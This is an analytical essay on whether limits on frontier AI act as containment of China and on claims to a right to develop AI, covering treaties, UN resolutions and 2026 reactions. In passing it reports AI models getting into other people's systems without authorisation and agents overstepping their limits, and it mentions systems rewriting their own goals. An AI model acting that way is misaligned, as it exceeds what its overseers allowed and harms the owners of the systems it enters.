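# AI restraint as containment, and the claim to a right to develop AI

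## Who leads, who trails, and why an equal limit can have unequal effects

Governments, researchers and some AI companies have proposed limits on how fast or how far developers may push the most capable AI systems. Restraint here means any deliberate limit on building or releasing such systems, whether by law, by treaty or by a company's own decision. China and many developing countries object to such limits, often making two claims together. They argue that restraint is a form of containment, intended to keep other countries behind, and that it would have that effect. They also claim that every state has an equal right to develop and use AI, and that international rules must respect or support that right.

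Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Unlike systems that do one job, such as reading X-rays, a single frontier model writes software, drafts contracts and works on research problems. Training one takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so few companies can do it. In late 2026 the United States leads, through Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China is a close second, and its developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent. Almost every other country has no frontier developer and uses, buys or adapts what American and Chinese companies make.

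So "trailing state", meaning any state behind the leader, covers both China and Malawi, which want different things from an agreement. China has a frontier industry that a limit could stop. Malawi has none, and its stake is in whether it can get hold of AI and do something useful with it. Some idea of the wider agenda comes from Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, who analysed 327 policy documents from four intergovernmental forums: the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and the G20. They found governments occupied with skills, farming, cross-border data and informal work, and unwilling to pick a side between Washington and Beijing. (The United States and China both belong to the last two forums, so the documents do not give a pure view from the trailing states.)

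### The kinds of restraint

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer must test for serious risks and reduce them. Developers may still exceed the threshold, which only determines which models carry these duties. Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training the model.

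Licensing goes further by requiring a developer to get official permission to train or release a model. Under pre-release testing, a model must be examined before the public gets access, with or without a power to block its release. China already has a version of this. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, though the assessment focuses much more on political content than on the dangers that worry advocates of a slowdown.

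A slowdown lowers the pace of improvement, and a pause stops it for a time. The idea moved from open letters to company leaders in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up, and that progress would still seem fast at the slower pace. The heads of OpenAI and other companies made their own commitments, which a panel of experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) bases the case less on the models than on the observation that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up.

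Export controls are national rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. In AI, they mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the best known are US controls on sales to China.

Export controls limit developers in other countries, while a threshold, a licensing law or a pause limits developers in the state that adopts it. A state that controls exports reduces its own chip makers' sales, but its AI developers can still go as fast as they like, and the country it targets has no say. Treaties fall between these cases. Every party consents, but a small country that has to sign to keep buying chips consents less freely than the country selling them.

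People on both sides of the argument treat self-limits and imposed limits as the same thing, sometimes with good reason, because one proposal can contain both. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei's essay did this. In it he asked American industry to slow itself down, and he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, to crack down on smuggling, and to close off Chinese access to data centres in other countries. A reader in Beijing asking whether "restraint" is aimed at China can find support for either answer in the essay.

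### A worked example

Suppose, as a harmless simplification, that one number could measure AI capability. The leading state is at 100 and the follower at 80, and both gain 20 points a year. The follower is then 20 points behind and needs a year to reach the leader's current level. Without any limit, this gap stays the same indefinitely.

Limits that sound even-handed can have different effects on the gap. A freeze today keeps it at 20 points for as long as the freeze lasts. Halving both speeds also keeps it at 20 points, but the follower now needs two years to cover that distance. A common ceiling at 140 closes the gap, because the leader reaches it after two years and has to wait there until the follower arrives after three. The table adds two cases in which only one side slows.

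| Limit | Leader after three years | Follower after three years | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 140 | One year |
| Freeze today for both | 100 | 80 | Cannot reach it until the freeze ends |
| Half speed for both | 130 | 110 | Two years |
| Common ceiling at 140 | 140 | 140 | Already level |
| Half speed for the leader only | 130 | 140 | Already ahead |
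| Half speed for the follower only | 160 | 110 | Five years |

Who loses from a limit therefore depends on its form, and small differences in wording can matter a lot. "Nobody goes beyond today's frontier" could mean a freeze, where each side stops where it stands and the follower stays at 80, or a ceiling at 100, where the follower catches up within a year.

Whether halving both speeds hurts the follower depends on what counts as an advantage. If it is the difference in capability at a given moment, nothing changes, because the gap stays at 20 points. But suppose that at 120 points a model can break into well-defended computer networks. At full speed the leader gets there after one year and the follower after two, so the leader has the ability to itself for a year. At half speed they take two years and four, so the leader's monopoly lasts twice as long, which would matter to the trailing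 state's military.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, in both capability and time. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its capability index, or four months. If both kinds of model improved half as fast, the same 8-point gap would amount to about eight months.

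The example also helps explain the opposite complaints that Amodei's package drew within the same week. Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script, while *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that it would help China. Each complaint fits a row of the table in which only one side slows down. If only American companies slow down, the follower overtakes them. If only China slows down, because it loses access to chips, the gap grows from 20 points to 50 in three years. If both measures take effect and each halves its target's speed, the result is the row where both run at half speed, and the gap stays the same in points but doubles in time. Nobody knows whether the two effects would be equal. A company's board can end a voluntary slowdown at its next meeting, but a chip shortage lasts until someone builds a factory, so the Chinese complaint is stronger than the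 arithmetic alone suggests.

The example leaves out some things that would change the answer. The two speeds need not stay equal, because a follower can copy published methods and a leader can use its models to speed up its own research. Training an equally capable model also takes less compute over time, so a fixed compute threshold may cover the leader's model this year but not an equally capable one that the follower trains two years later. And a country at 10 points with no developer gains nothing directly from a ceiling at 140, because it has no means of reaching it. Its position depends on whether those at the top will sell or share what they have.

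### Three meanings of "containment"

The word "containment" comes from the American Cold War policy of hemming in the Soviet Union, and it carries an accusation of intent. People who apply it to AI restraint may be making any of three claims.

People who describe an AI limit as containment may mean that those who wrote it *intend* to hold other countries back. This is a claim about motives, and the evidence for it is what officials and lobbyists wrote, said and chose when they had alternatives. Or they may mean that the limit would *have the effect* of holding others back, whatever anyone intended. Evidence like the table above bears on this claim. Or they may mean that someone *could use* the limit that way later. This is a claim about powers, and it depends on who grants the licences, who sends the inspectors, who may change the threshold, and what a refused applicant can do about it.

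A restraint on AI may be intended to contain China, have that effect, or be used that way later, and any one of these can be true without the others. A scientist who fears that AI will escape human control may urge an immediate freeze without thinking of China, but the freeze would still lock in the American lead. A chip control openly meant to slow a rival may fail because the rival smuggles chips or learns to make them. An inspection agency may treat everyone fairly for ten years, then favor one side under a new director. An American negotiator who denies any intent to contain China has therefore answered only the first claim. Nor does a Chinese negotiator show that a rule was designed to contain China by proving that its effects would be unequal. The claim about later use is the hardest to rebut because it requires no evidence of bad faith today, only a rule loose enough to permit such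 use.

### The right to development

The claim of a right to AI draws on an older dispute over whether development is a human right. The Senegalese jurist Kéba M'Baye proposed in 1972 that it is. Former colonies had won political independence but remained economically dependent, and in the 1970s they campaigned at the United Nations for a "New International Economic Order" with better terms of trade and easier access to technology. The right to development grew out of that campaign. Its main statement is the *1986 Declaration on the Right to Development*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 4 December that year. Article 1 calls the right inalienable and gives it to "every human person and all peoples", who are entitled to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development.

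The vote was 146 to 1, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against, and Japan, Israel, the United Kingdom, West Germany and four Nordic countries abstained. *The Human Right to Development* (Marks, 2004) traces the American position to the start of the drafting in 1981, when the Reagan administration told the other members that the text must not revive the New International Economic Order or create any entitlement to a transfer of resources. The United States voted against the text even though the drafters had met those terms.

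The Declaration is legally weak because it is a General Assembly resolution and binds no one. In *Declaration on the Right to Development*, an introduction for the UN's legal library, Subedi credits it with moral and political force but notes that it prescribes no specific course of action and does not spell out what anyone owes to whom. Later declarations repeated the right, including one at Vienna in 1993 that the United States accepted. Binding versions exist only in regional treaties, chiefly the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. One of the cases Subedi lists under that charter was brought by the Endorois, a community in Kenya, against their own government, not by a state complaining that a richer state had withheld something.

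For AI, the most important part of the dispute is who holds the right. Mussi (2026), in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, recounts that during the drafting northern governments held that human rights belong to individuals, southern governments held that this one belongs to collectives, and the phrase about persons and peoples was the compromise. Subedi thinks the text can also be read as giving rights to states, though he sees the state mainly as the party that owes the duty. The United States rejects the idea outright. *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development* (Global Policy UN Watch, 2024) records its delegate objecting in debate that "states do not have human rights" and that the right has no agreed meaning. A few weeks earlier, Mihir Kanade, who led the drafting of a proposed treaty, had argued that denying the right's collective side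 makes no sense, because the first article of both main human rights covenants of 1966 already lets all peoples pursue their development freely. His argument is a good one for peoples, but it does not extend to states, and a government that wants to train a frontier model is claiming something for the state.

The text arguably supports a right to share in the benefits of AI more than a right to build the most powerful systems. It refers to participation, fair distribution and the well-being of the whole population. It also treats arms control as a way to support development, and Article 7 calls for general disarmament under effective international control. Nothing in it suggests that a right to develop rules out limits on dangerous technology if those limits apply to everyone.

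Developing countries have tried for years to turn the Declaration into a treaty. A UN working group finished a draft covenant in July 2023, and the Human Rights Council sent it to the General Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *The right to development* (2024), a resolution that took up the draft, passed by 132 votes to 25 with 30 abstentions, a much less lopsided result than in 1986. Chile abstained in committee because it saw no broad consensus that a treaty was needed and thought the right's content and scope were not fully clear, so the division is not simply between rich and poor countries. A covenant would also bind only the states that ratify it, and the United States, whose export licences matter most for AI, is unlikely to do so.

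The United States also defends its freedom to impose economic measures. In July 2026 it voted against a UN declaration on cities, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026). Its delegate objected to a paragraph urging states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law and impede development, and defended sanctions as a legitimate tool of foreign policy. She also objected to passages on technology transfer, climate and gender, so the vote is weak evidence of the US position on chips in particular.

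Two months later the UN marked the Declaration's fortieth anniversary. Zhang (2026), in *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*, reported that China's representative, Sun Lei, backed the treaty, opposed unilateral sanctions and named AI among the challenges that call for joint efforts. Sun also said that all countries have an equal right to pursue economic and social development, whereas the 1986 Declaration gives the right to persons and peoples.

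## China's case that AI restraint is containment

Sun Lei's claim of an equal right for all countries was about development in general. China had made the same claim for AI three years earlier, in the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment the day before. The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, covered both events in *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and presented the Initiative as the open alternative to an American "blockade". Claims of a right to develop AI have appeared alongside complaints about the chip controls ever since.

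### The Initiative of 2023

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in 2023. Its central clause, in the English text, is that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. As in Sun's version, the right belongs to countries, so China cannot simply rely on the 1986 Declaration to support it. American officials and executives often argue that democracies should lead in AI, and with the words "social system" China replies that a country's form of government has no bearing on what it may build. The word "should" marks the equal right as a proposal. The Initiative is not binding and cites no treaty that grants the right.

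China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries" from developing AI, and drawing ideological lines for that purpose. This is an accusation about intent, so a group of democracies that agreed on safety tests among themselves and left China out for lack of time or trust would fall outside the clause, unless someone could show that the members had formed the group to obstruct other countries.

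In the next, broader sentence, China opposes creating barriers and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual UN term for sanctions and similar pressure that a state applies on its own authority, and the chip controls were the obvious example in October 2023. China's claim is about the effect of such measures, since refusing a licence disrupts supply whatever the motive. The text does not define "monopolies", and a reader could apply the word to a single company that dominates its market, such as the American chip designer Nvidia, as easily as to a government.

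The clauses on procedure reflect China's worry that others could later turn the rules against it. China asks for decisions by consensus, which would give it a veto. It also asks for a larger voice for developing countries, equal rules for all, and talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told the Global Times at the launch that countries lagging behind in AI should help set the rules instead of having to obey rules that others set.

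Alongside these clauses, which read like a trade complaint, the Initiative calls for risk-based testing and assessment, tiered management, and AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Taken literally, this would require a company to refrain from building its next model if it could not ensure control over it, which is close to what advocates of a slowdown want. But the Initiative does not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. It also calls for full respect for differences between countries' policies, which in practice leaves those decisions to each government.

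In the Initiative, China objects to limits that one state or a closed group imposes on others, not to all limits. A threshold that every state had agreed to would not violate the clauses on groups, monopolies and coercion, although a state behind in AI could still oppose a freeze by invoking its equal right to develop the technology.

### What the Action Plan of 2025 changed

On 26 July 2025, Shanghai's annual World AI Conference and an accompanying high-level meeting issued a longer, thirteen-point text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). China's foreign ministry published it the same day. The two documents share much of their content and differ mostly in the parts relevant to containment.

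| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement to AI | Equal rights for all countries to develop and use it | No equal right; support for countries, especially in the Global South, in developing AI that suits their conditions |
| Obstacles | Opposition to ideological lines, exclusive groups, monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | A call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
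| Control | AI always under human control | "Controllability" as a general aim |
| Military AI | Prudence, above all from major countries | No mention |
| Risk | Testing and assessment by level of risk | The same, with shared information on threats, emergency response and mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| Help for developing countries | Cooperation and assistance in general terms | Infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets |
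| Institutions | UN discussions on a new international institution | Support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance |

The accusation of containment has almost gone. What remains is a remark about effect, that technology barriers exist and ought to come down, with no word on who put them up or why. The commitment on human control is weaker as well, so the change was not a straight trade of grievance for safety. (The practical side of safety did grow: two countries that recognise each other's assessments have to agree first on what a passing model looks like.)

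China gave no public reason for the softer wording. The type of document may explain much of the change, because a plan that asks all parties to build laboratories together is a poor place to list complaints against one of them. China's own position had also shifted. In 2023 it wrote mainly as a country that others were obstructing, while in the plan it encourages "leading countries in AI", a group that plainly includes China, to help the rest. It did not withdraw the earlier text. At the first session of the UN dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, its ambassador Jia Guide still presented the Initiative as China's contribution. That same month, 29 countries signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

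### The argument put together

Neither document contains a full argument that restraint is containment. In 2023 the target was export controls, and few people in power were proposing to slow AI down. Chinese commentators supplied the rest in 2026. Assembled from their articles, the argument runs like this:

1. The leading state restricts what its rival needs in order to catch up.
2. Companies in the leading state propose limits on everyone's progress once they are ahead and the rival is closing in.
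3. Such limits would keep the present order in place.
4. The limits therefore serve the lead.

The US restrictions are documented, and they now cover finished models as well as chips. Hu Dingkun (2026) pointed to the limits on models in *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real supervillain of global AI?"), a commentary for the state-run Science and Technology Daily. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models and temporarily barred all foreign organisations and nationals from using them. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whom the US government had vetted. Hu concludes that Washington is creating a technology gap in the name of safety.

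These cases support China's argument more than the chip controls do, because in both the safety measure was itself the exclusion of foreigners. The Anthropic case is the stronger example. A government worried about misuse could vet users individually, whereas a rule based on nationality excludes legitimate users, such as a hospital in Nairobi, and still admits criminals in Ohio.

The companies' motives are harder to establish. In his column *美国的科学叛徒们惊叫“狼来了”，煽动白宫封杀中国AI奇兵* ("America's traitors to science cry wolf"), Hu Xijin (2026), the former editor of the Global Times, compares their statements with their commercial position. In January Amodei likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and in May Anthropic published a long essay in favour of tighter controls. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good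 as the American ones and far cheaper. An OpenAI executive attacked the model, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused the executive of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning the use of rules to keep out competitors. Hu could therefore quote an American official to support the charge that the laboratories want protection.

Hu, like most of the Chinese commentators who followed, conflates a company's wish for protection from cheap rivals with a state's wish to hold China down. OpenAI would have the same commercial reason to fear a free model from Texas. The distinction matters for any negotiation, since a rule that treated Chinese and American open-weight models alike would address the charge of containment but not the charge of monopoly.

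Limits on AI would keep the present order in place if they took the form of a freeze, but not if they set a common ceiling. The Chinese commentaries do not draw this distinction, but they hardly needed to in the case of Amodei's package, because he had made preserving the lead part of its terms. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China.

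The four steps show at most that the limits would help the United States keep its lead. Concluding that Americans propose them for that purpose also requires the premise that the same people would not propose them if the United States were behind. Ma Jihua adds this premise in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, arguing that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. The timing fits, since Chinese models had nearly caught up by then.

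The timing of Amodei's essay fits alarm about AI risk as well as it fits worry about Kimi. Chen's own article records that, in the weeks before the essay, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cyber risk, and Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had got into other people's systems without authorisation. A limit that protects the leader's position can also lower the risk of a disaster, and the Chinese argument does not address that possibility, even if every step holds.

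### The replies of September 2026

Relations between China and the United States were already poor when the slowdown essay appeared on 12 September. Three days earlier Hu Xijin had published *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲* (2026) ("The Americans are truly desperate"), a list of recent American statements about Chinese AI. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned that nothing else would matter if China got ahead. The deputy director of the CIA had called private Chinese technology companies legitimate targets for spying. A Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, had by Hu's account suggested that the United States consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to reach human-level AI first. Hu granted that a think tank does not make policy, and thought that the two governments needed to talk. Still, a reader of his list was unlikely to take a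 proposal for shared caution at face value so soon afterwards.

The phrase "Cold War script" came from the Chinese-language Global Times, not from the government. The newspaper ran it on 13 September in a commentary that Beijing Daily reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). The commentary contains the most direct claim about intent in any of these texts, that the real purpose is to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global governance. As evidence, the newspaper cites the order of steps in Amodei's plan, which was to widen the gap first and then negotiate a joint slowdown with China, on conditions. It also lists three measures as containment: the ban on selling chips and chip-making machines, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of somebody else's),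 and protection of model weights from theft and hacking.

The last item is weak. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model, and a laboratory that feared only terrorists would guard them just as closely. The commentary's better argument doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. It concedes that AI brings real dangers that all countries share, including loss of control, and argues that a plan to manage the pace of AI makes no sense if it leaves out one of the largest suppliers.

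The government said much less. Asked about the executives' calls on Monday 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports little else from his reply. Guo did not use the word containment, mention a right to develop AI, or say whether China would slow down if others did. He also left unclear which fear he meant. Xinhua's report mentions mounting fears about the misuse of AI, while Chen's article for the Global Times applies the remark to fear of China. Guo's words fit either reading, and at most hint at motive.

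Later accounts have made the ministry's reply sound tougher than it was. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy, but the newspapers added the part about supremacy.

The government also had its own worries about AI. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the minister of state security published an essay that same weekend on six main risks of the technology, including the danger to the security of China's political regime. Amodei feared systems that slip out of human control or help people do great harm. The two lists overlap, but a government whose list includes threats to its own rule has reasons to control AI that do not depend on slowing frontier development.

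Not all state media used the Cold War framing. The Shanghai outlet The Paper, in *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026) ("Three giants hit the brakes together: will AI expansion slow?"), reported the calls on 15 September as a response to AI agents that had overstepped their limits and to a former Anthropic employee's public warning.

The English-language Global Times went furthest on 16 September, when Qi's article presented the executives who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused any moratorium as partners in one effort to contain China. Li Yong, a trade researcher, said that both camps saw AI as the key to American hegemony. This is partly right, because both did talk constantly about staying ahead. But if slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as containment, no American choice could be evidence against the theory, so it is little help to a Chinese official deciding how to answer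 a particular offer.

Ma made a testable prediction when he told Qi that no company would actually slow down. He said each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. The Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published on 18 September and presented by its reporters as an investigation, made a similar argument. The reporters accepted that safety concerns were legitimate but noted that the companies were speeding up their work on computing power, new models and preparations for going public. They inferred that the motive for the calls was market dominance.

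By the end of November, the prediction looked shakier. Faisal reports that in essays published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company had slowed its internal work even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Six weeks is not long, and Anthropic spent part of the time securing its model weights, which the Chinese commentary of 13 September had counted as a containment measure. Even so, Ma had said this kind of delay would never happen.

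Scholars quoted in the same newspapers tended to be more careful than the headlines. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not *become* a tool to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries. This objection concerns how governance might later be used, and it leaves room for rules that would do neither. Xin's main complaint was that Washington was doing too little about safety because concern with containing China had pushed the long-term risks aside. In an August interview for Suo (2026), *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* ("Former US defence official hypes a 'China AI threat'"), Wang Yiwei of Renmin University defended open-source release as the right course for Chinese companies but conceded that it brings safety risks, which China should face up to and contain through rules and cooperation.

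### Hong Kong, December 2026

Between September and December, the official tone on risk became more serious. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflicted with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan considered this the strongest language on the subject to have appeared in such an authoritative outlet, according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown. A few days later Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither side gave much detail.

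On 2 December, two days after the new American essays came out, three universities, one each from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore, held a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Xinhua's report, Xie (2026), *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* ("Experts gather in Hong Kong to discuss global AI governance"), covers the welcome speeches but leaves out the argument over slowing down AI. The South China Morning Post reported that argument the next day, and Kanchwala (2026), *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, gives a fairly full account of the newspaper's report.

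Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the forum that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it over one concern or another. Gao did accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace. His model was civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped engineers from improving aircraft, and he proposed requiring developers to report incidents, as airlines do.

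Neither Gong nor Gao relied on the containment argument. Gong's mention of vested interests comes closest, but it was about company chiefs, and an American critic of those companies could have said the same. They argued that a general slowdown is the wrong tool, whoever proposes it. This position is stronger than the one in the Global Times because it doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. It is also more open to evidence. Someone who rejects a slowdown as a plot will reject the next version too, whereas Gao would presumably have to reconsider if frontier systems in general began to rewrite their own goals.

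Much of the discussion was about whether they are close to doing so. The panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would break through the limits they had set for it. Xue did not endorse a slowdown, but the warning matters for Gao's rule, because a regulator can confine restrictions to the systems that will exceed their design only if someone can identify them beforehand. Otherwise, the regulator has to wait for an accident or restrict a wider class of models than Gao had in mind. Gong's incident reports would help with the next such system, but only if the first accident was small.

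## Developing countries' case for a right to AI

The panellists in Hong Kong were arguing over whether to slow down, a decision that Kenya and Indonesia do not face. Governments there complain that they have too little AI and get it on terms that others set. When they speak of a right to AI, they usually ask for something specific, such as chips, open models, training places, money or a vote. China backs most of these requests and belongs to several of the groups that make them, so it is easy to mistake them for China's own. India is an exception because it has a large AI programme and its own policy.

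### Who has the computing power

Very few countries have the machines that train and run AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 large installations and found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance, China 15 percent, and all other countries about 10 percent. They estimate that their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so these shares are rough. Researchers at the University of Oxford mapped the big cloud companies' AI data centres in 2025 and found them in just over 30 countries, with hardly any in Africa or South America.

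A country without such data centres can rent computing power from abroad, and rented computers can manage a hospital's appointments as well as local ones. But the owner or the owner's government can cut off access, as the US government temporarily did with the two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Private companies also provide most of the money. *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025), a policy brief from the UN trade and development agency UNCTAD, puts industry's worldwide spending on AI in 2021 at more than $340 billion. US federal agencies outside the defence department invested $1.5 billion. This is a problem for anyone who frames access to AI as a right held against other states, because most of what developing countries want belongs to companies. For example, a US government promise to share AI with everyone would not oblige Nvidia to sell its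 chips cheaply.

The requests reflect a fear of lasting dependence. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that developing countries may long remain suppliers of data, buyers of foreign products and followers of rules made elsewhere. The team also expects rivalry between the great powers to make this worse, since export controls and diverging standards narrow the choices of smaller states that have no part in the rivalry.

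### What governments ask for

Some governments want to own computing power and are already paying for it. Brazil plans to invest 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, in AI over four years, according to Yao, and its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has repeatedly attacked the big technology companies' hold on the field. In Malaysia, a local company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. Yao calls the Malaysian system sovereign, which overstates its independence. Malaysia has gained a useful second supplier, but if Beijing cut it off, it could keep using the model weights it had downloaded but might not be able to replace its chips as they wore out.

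For countries that cannot afford data centres, UNCTAD proposes a shared facility modelled on CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where member states pool the cost of particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. It also proposes common repositories of open data and open-source software. Open models matter because they are the one part of frontier AI that a poor country can have almost for free. The Kenyan scholar Adhere Cavince made this case in a commentary for Kenya's state broadcaster, arguing that a programmer in Nairobi or Lagos can adapt a Chinese open model to local languages and laws without paying Silicon Valley companies. China Daily's website summarised the commentary in *【中国那些事儿】赋能发展中国家 世界人工智能合作组织推动弥合全球智能鸿沟* (2026) ("Empowering developing countries").

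The African texts contain many requests for money and training. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed in July 2024, is mostly about using AI for development, building skills and infrastructure, and attracting investment, though it also aims to reduce risks. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a fund for the continent and set a target of raising $60 billion from public, private and philanthropic sources. South Africa used its presidency of the G20 that year to promote five AI innovation centres in Africa, for farming, health care, education and similar uses. Groups of states that have included financing in a joint text have kept it optional. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic bloc that includes China, Russia, India and Central Asian states, agreed to support AI investment projects "on a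 voluntary basis", according to the text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

Many governments also object that others wrote the rules without them. The usual evidence is a UN advisory body's finding, repeated by UNCTAD, that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Members of the G7 led most of the initiatives. The count is accurate, but the seven are declarations, sets of principles and one treaty, and none of them binds a country that stayed out. Some developing countries also took part. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

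Zambia may still have a grievance about rules that don't bind it, because companies build their products to suit the rules of their largest markets and then sell the same products everywhere. A safety test written in London covers the dangers its writers thought of, and they may not have thought to check whether a chatbot gives lethal medical advice in Hausa. The people who would notice that gap were not invited to take part. This is an argument for wider participation in safety work, but it doesn't support the idea that the work is a pretext.

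The demand closest to China's concerns is for freedom from restrictions. The Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, the group and China declared that states dominant in information technology should not use their advantage to contain or suppress the legitimate development of others. So the word containment was in a developing-country text a month before Xi announced his Initiative. (Cuba, which has lived under an American embargo for decades, was the host, and that may account for some of the sharpness.)

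Export controls, though, are a distant problem for most of the group. Shortages of electricity, money and engineers would hold Lesotho back long before it needed a licence for the newest chips. The restrictions matter more to middle-income countries that plan large data centres, and a US licence rule of November 2026 that affects Brazil and Indonesia has made them more pressing for these countries.

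BRICS, the group that Brazil, Russia, India and China founded and have since enlarged, took up several of these demands in a statement on AI governance issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders linked AI to digital sovereignty and the right to development. Yao records that they also opposed dividing governance among competing bodies and wanted the UN at the centre. Every state has a seat in a UN process, so asking for one is largely the same as asking for a seat.

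The Havana declaration, the African Union's strategy, the Kigali declaration, the BRICS statement and UNCTAD's brief do not propose any plan to limit frontier AI, such as a compute threshold, a licence to train large models, a slowdown or a pause. UNCTAD's brief comes closest, suggesting that companies should report publicly on how their systems work and what effects they have, at first voluntarily and later by law, with penalties and restrictions on deployment for those that do not comply. Those restrictions would apply equally to small and frontier models.

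Governments in the Global South have hardly discussed a slowdown, so the record doesn't support commentators who say they oppose one. Their silence isn't consent either, and a government that has spent three years asking for more AI may well dislike a proposal for less of it. But the five that signed the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged the danger, so a government can evidently be concerned about frontier risk and still demand access to AI.

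### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus. The leading powers, the United States and China, each sponsored one and supported the other. The US resolution, 78/265, was adopted on 21 March and concerns safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China's resolution, 78/311, was adopted on 1 July and concerns international cooperation in AI capacity building, which means help with the infrastructure, skills, data and institutions that a country needs to develop, use and govern AI.

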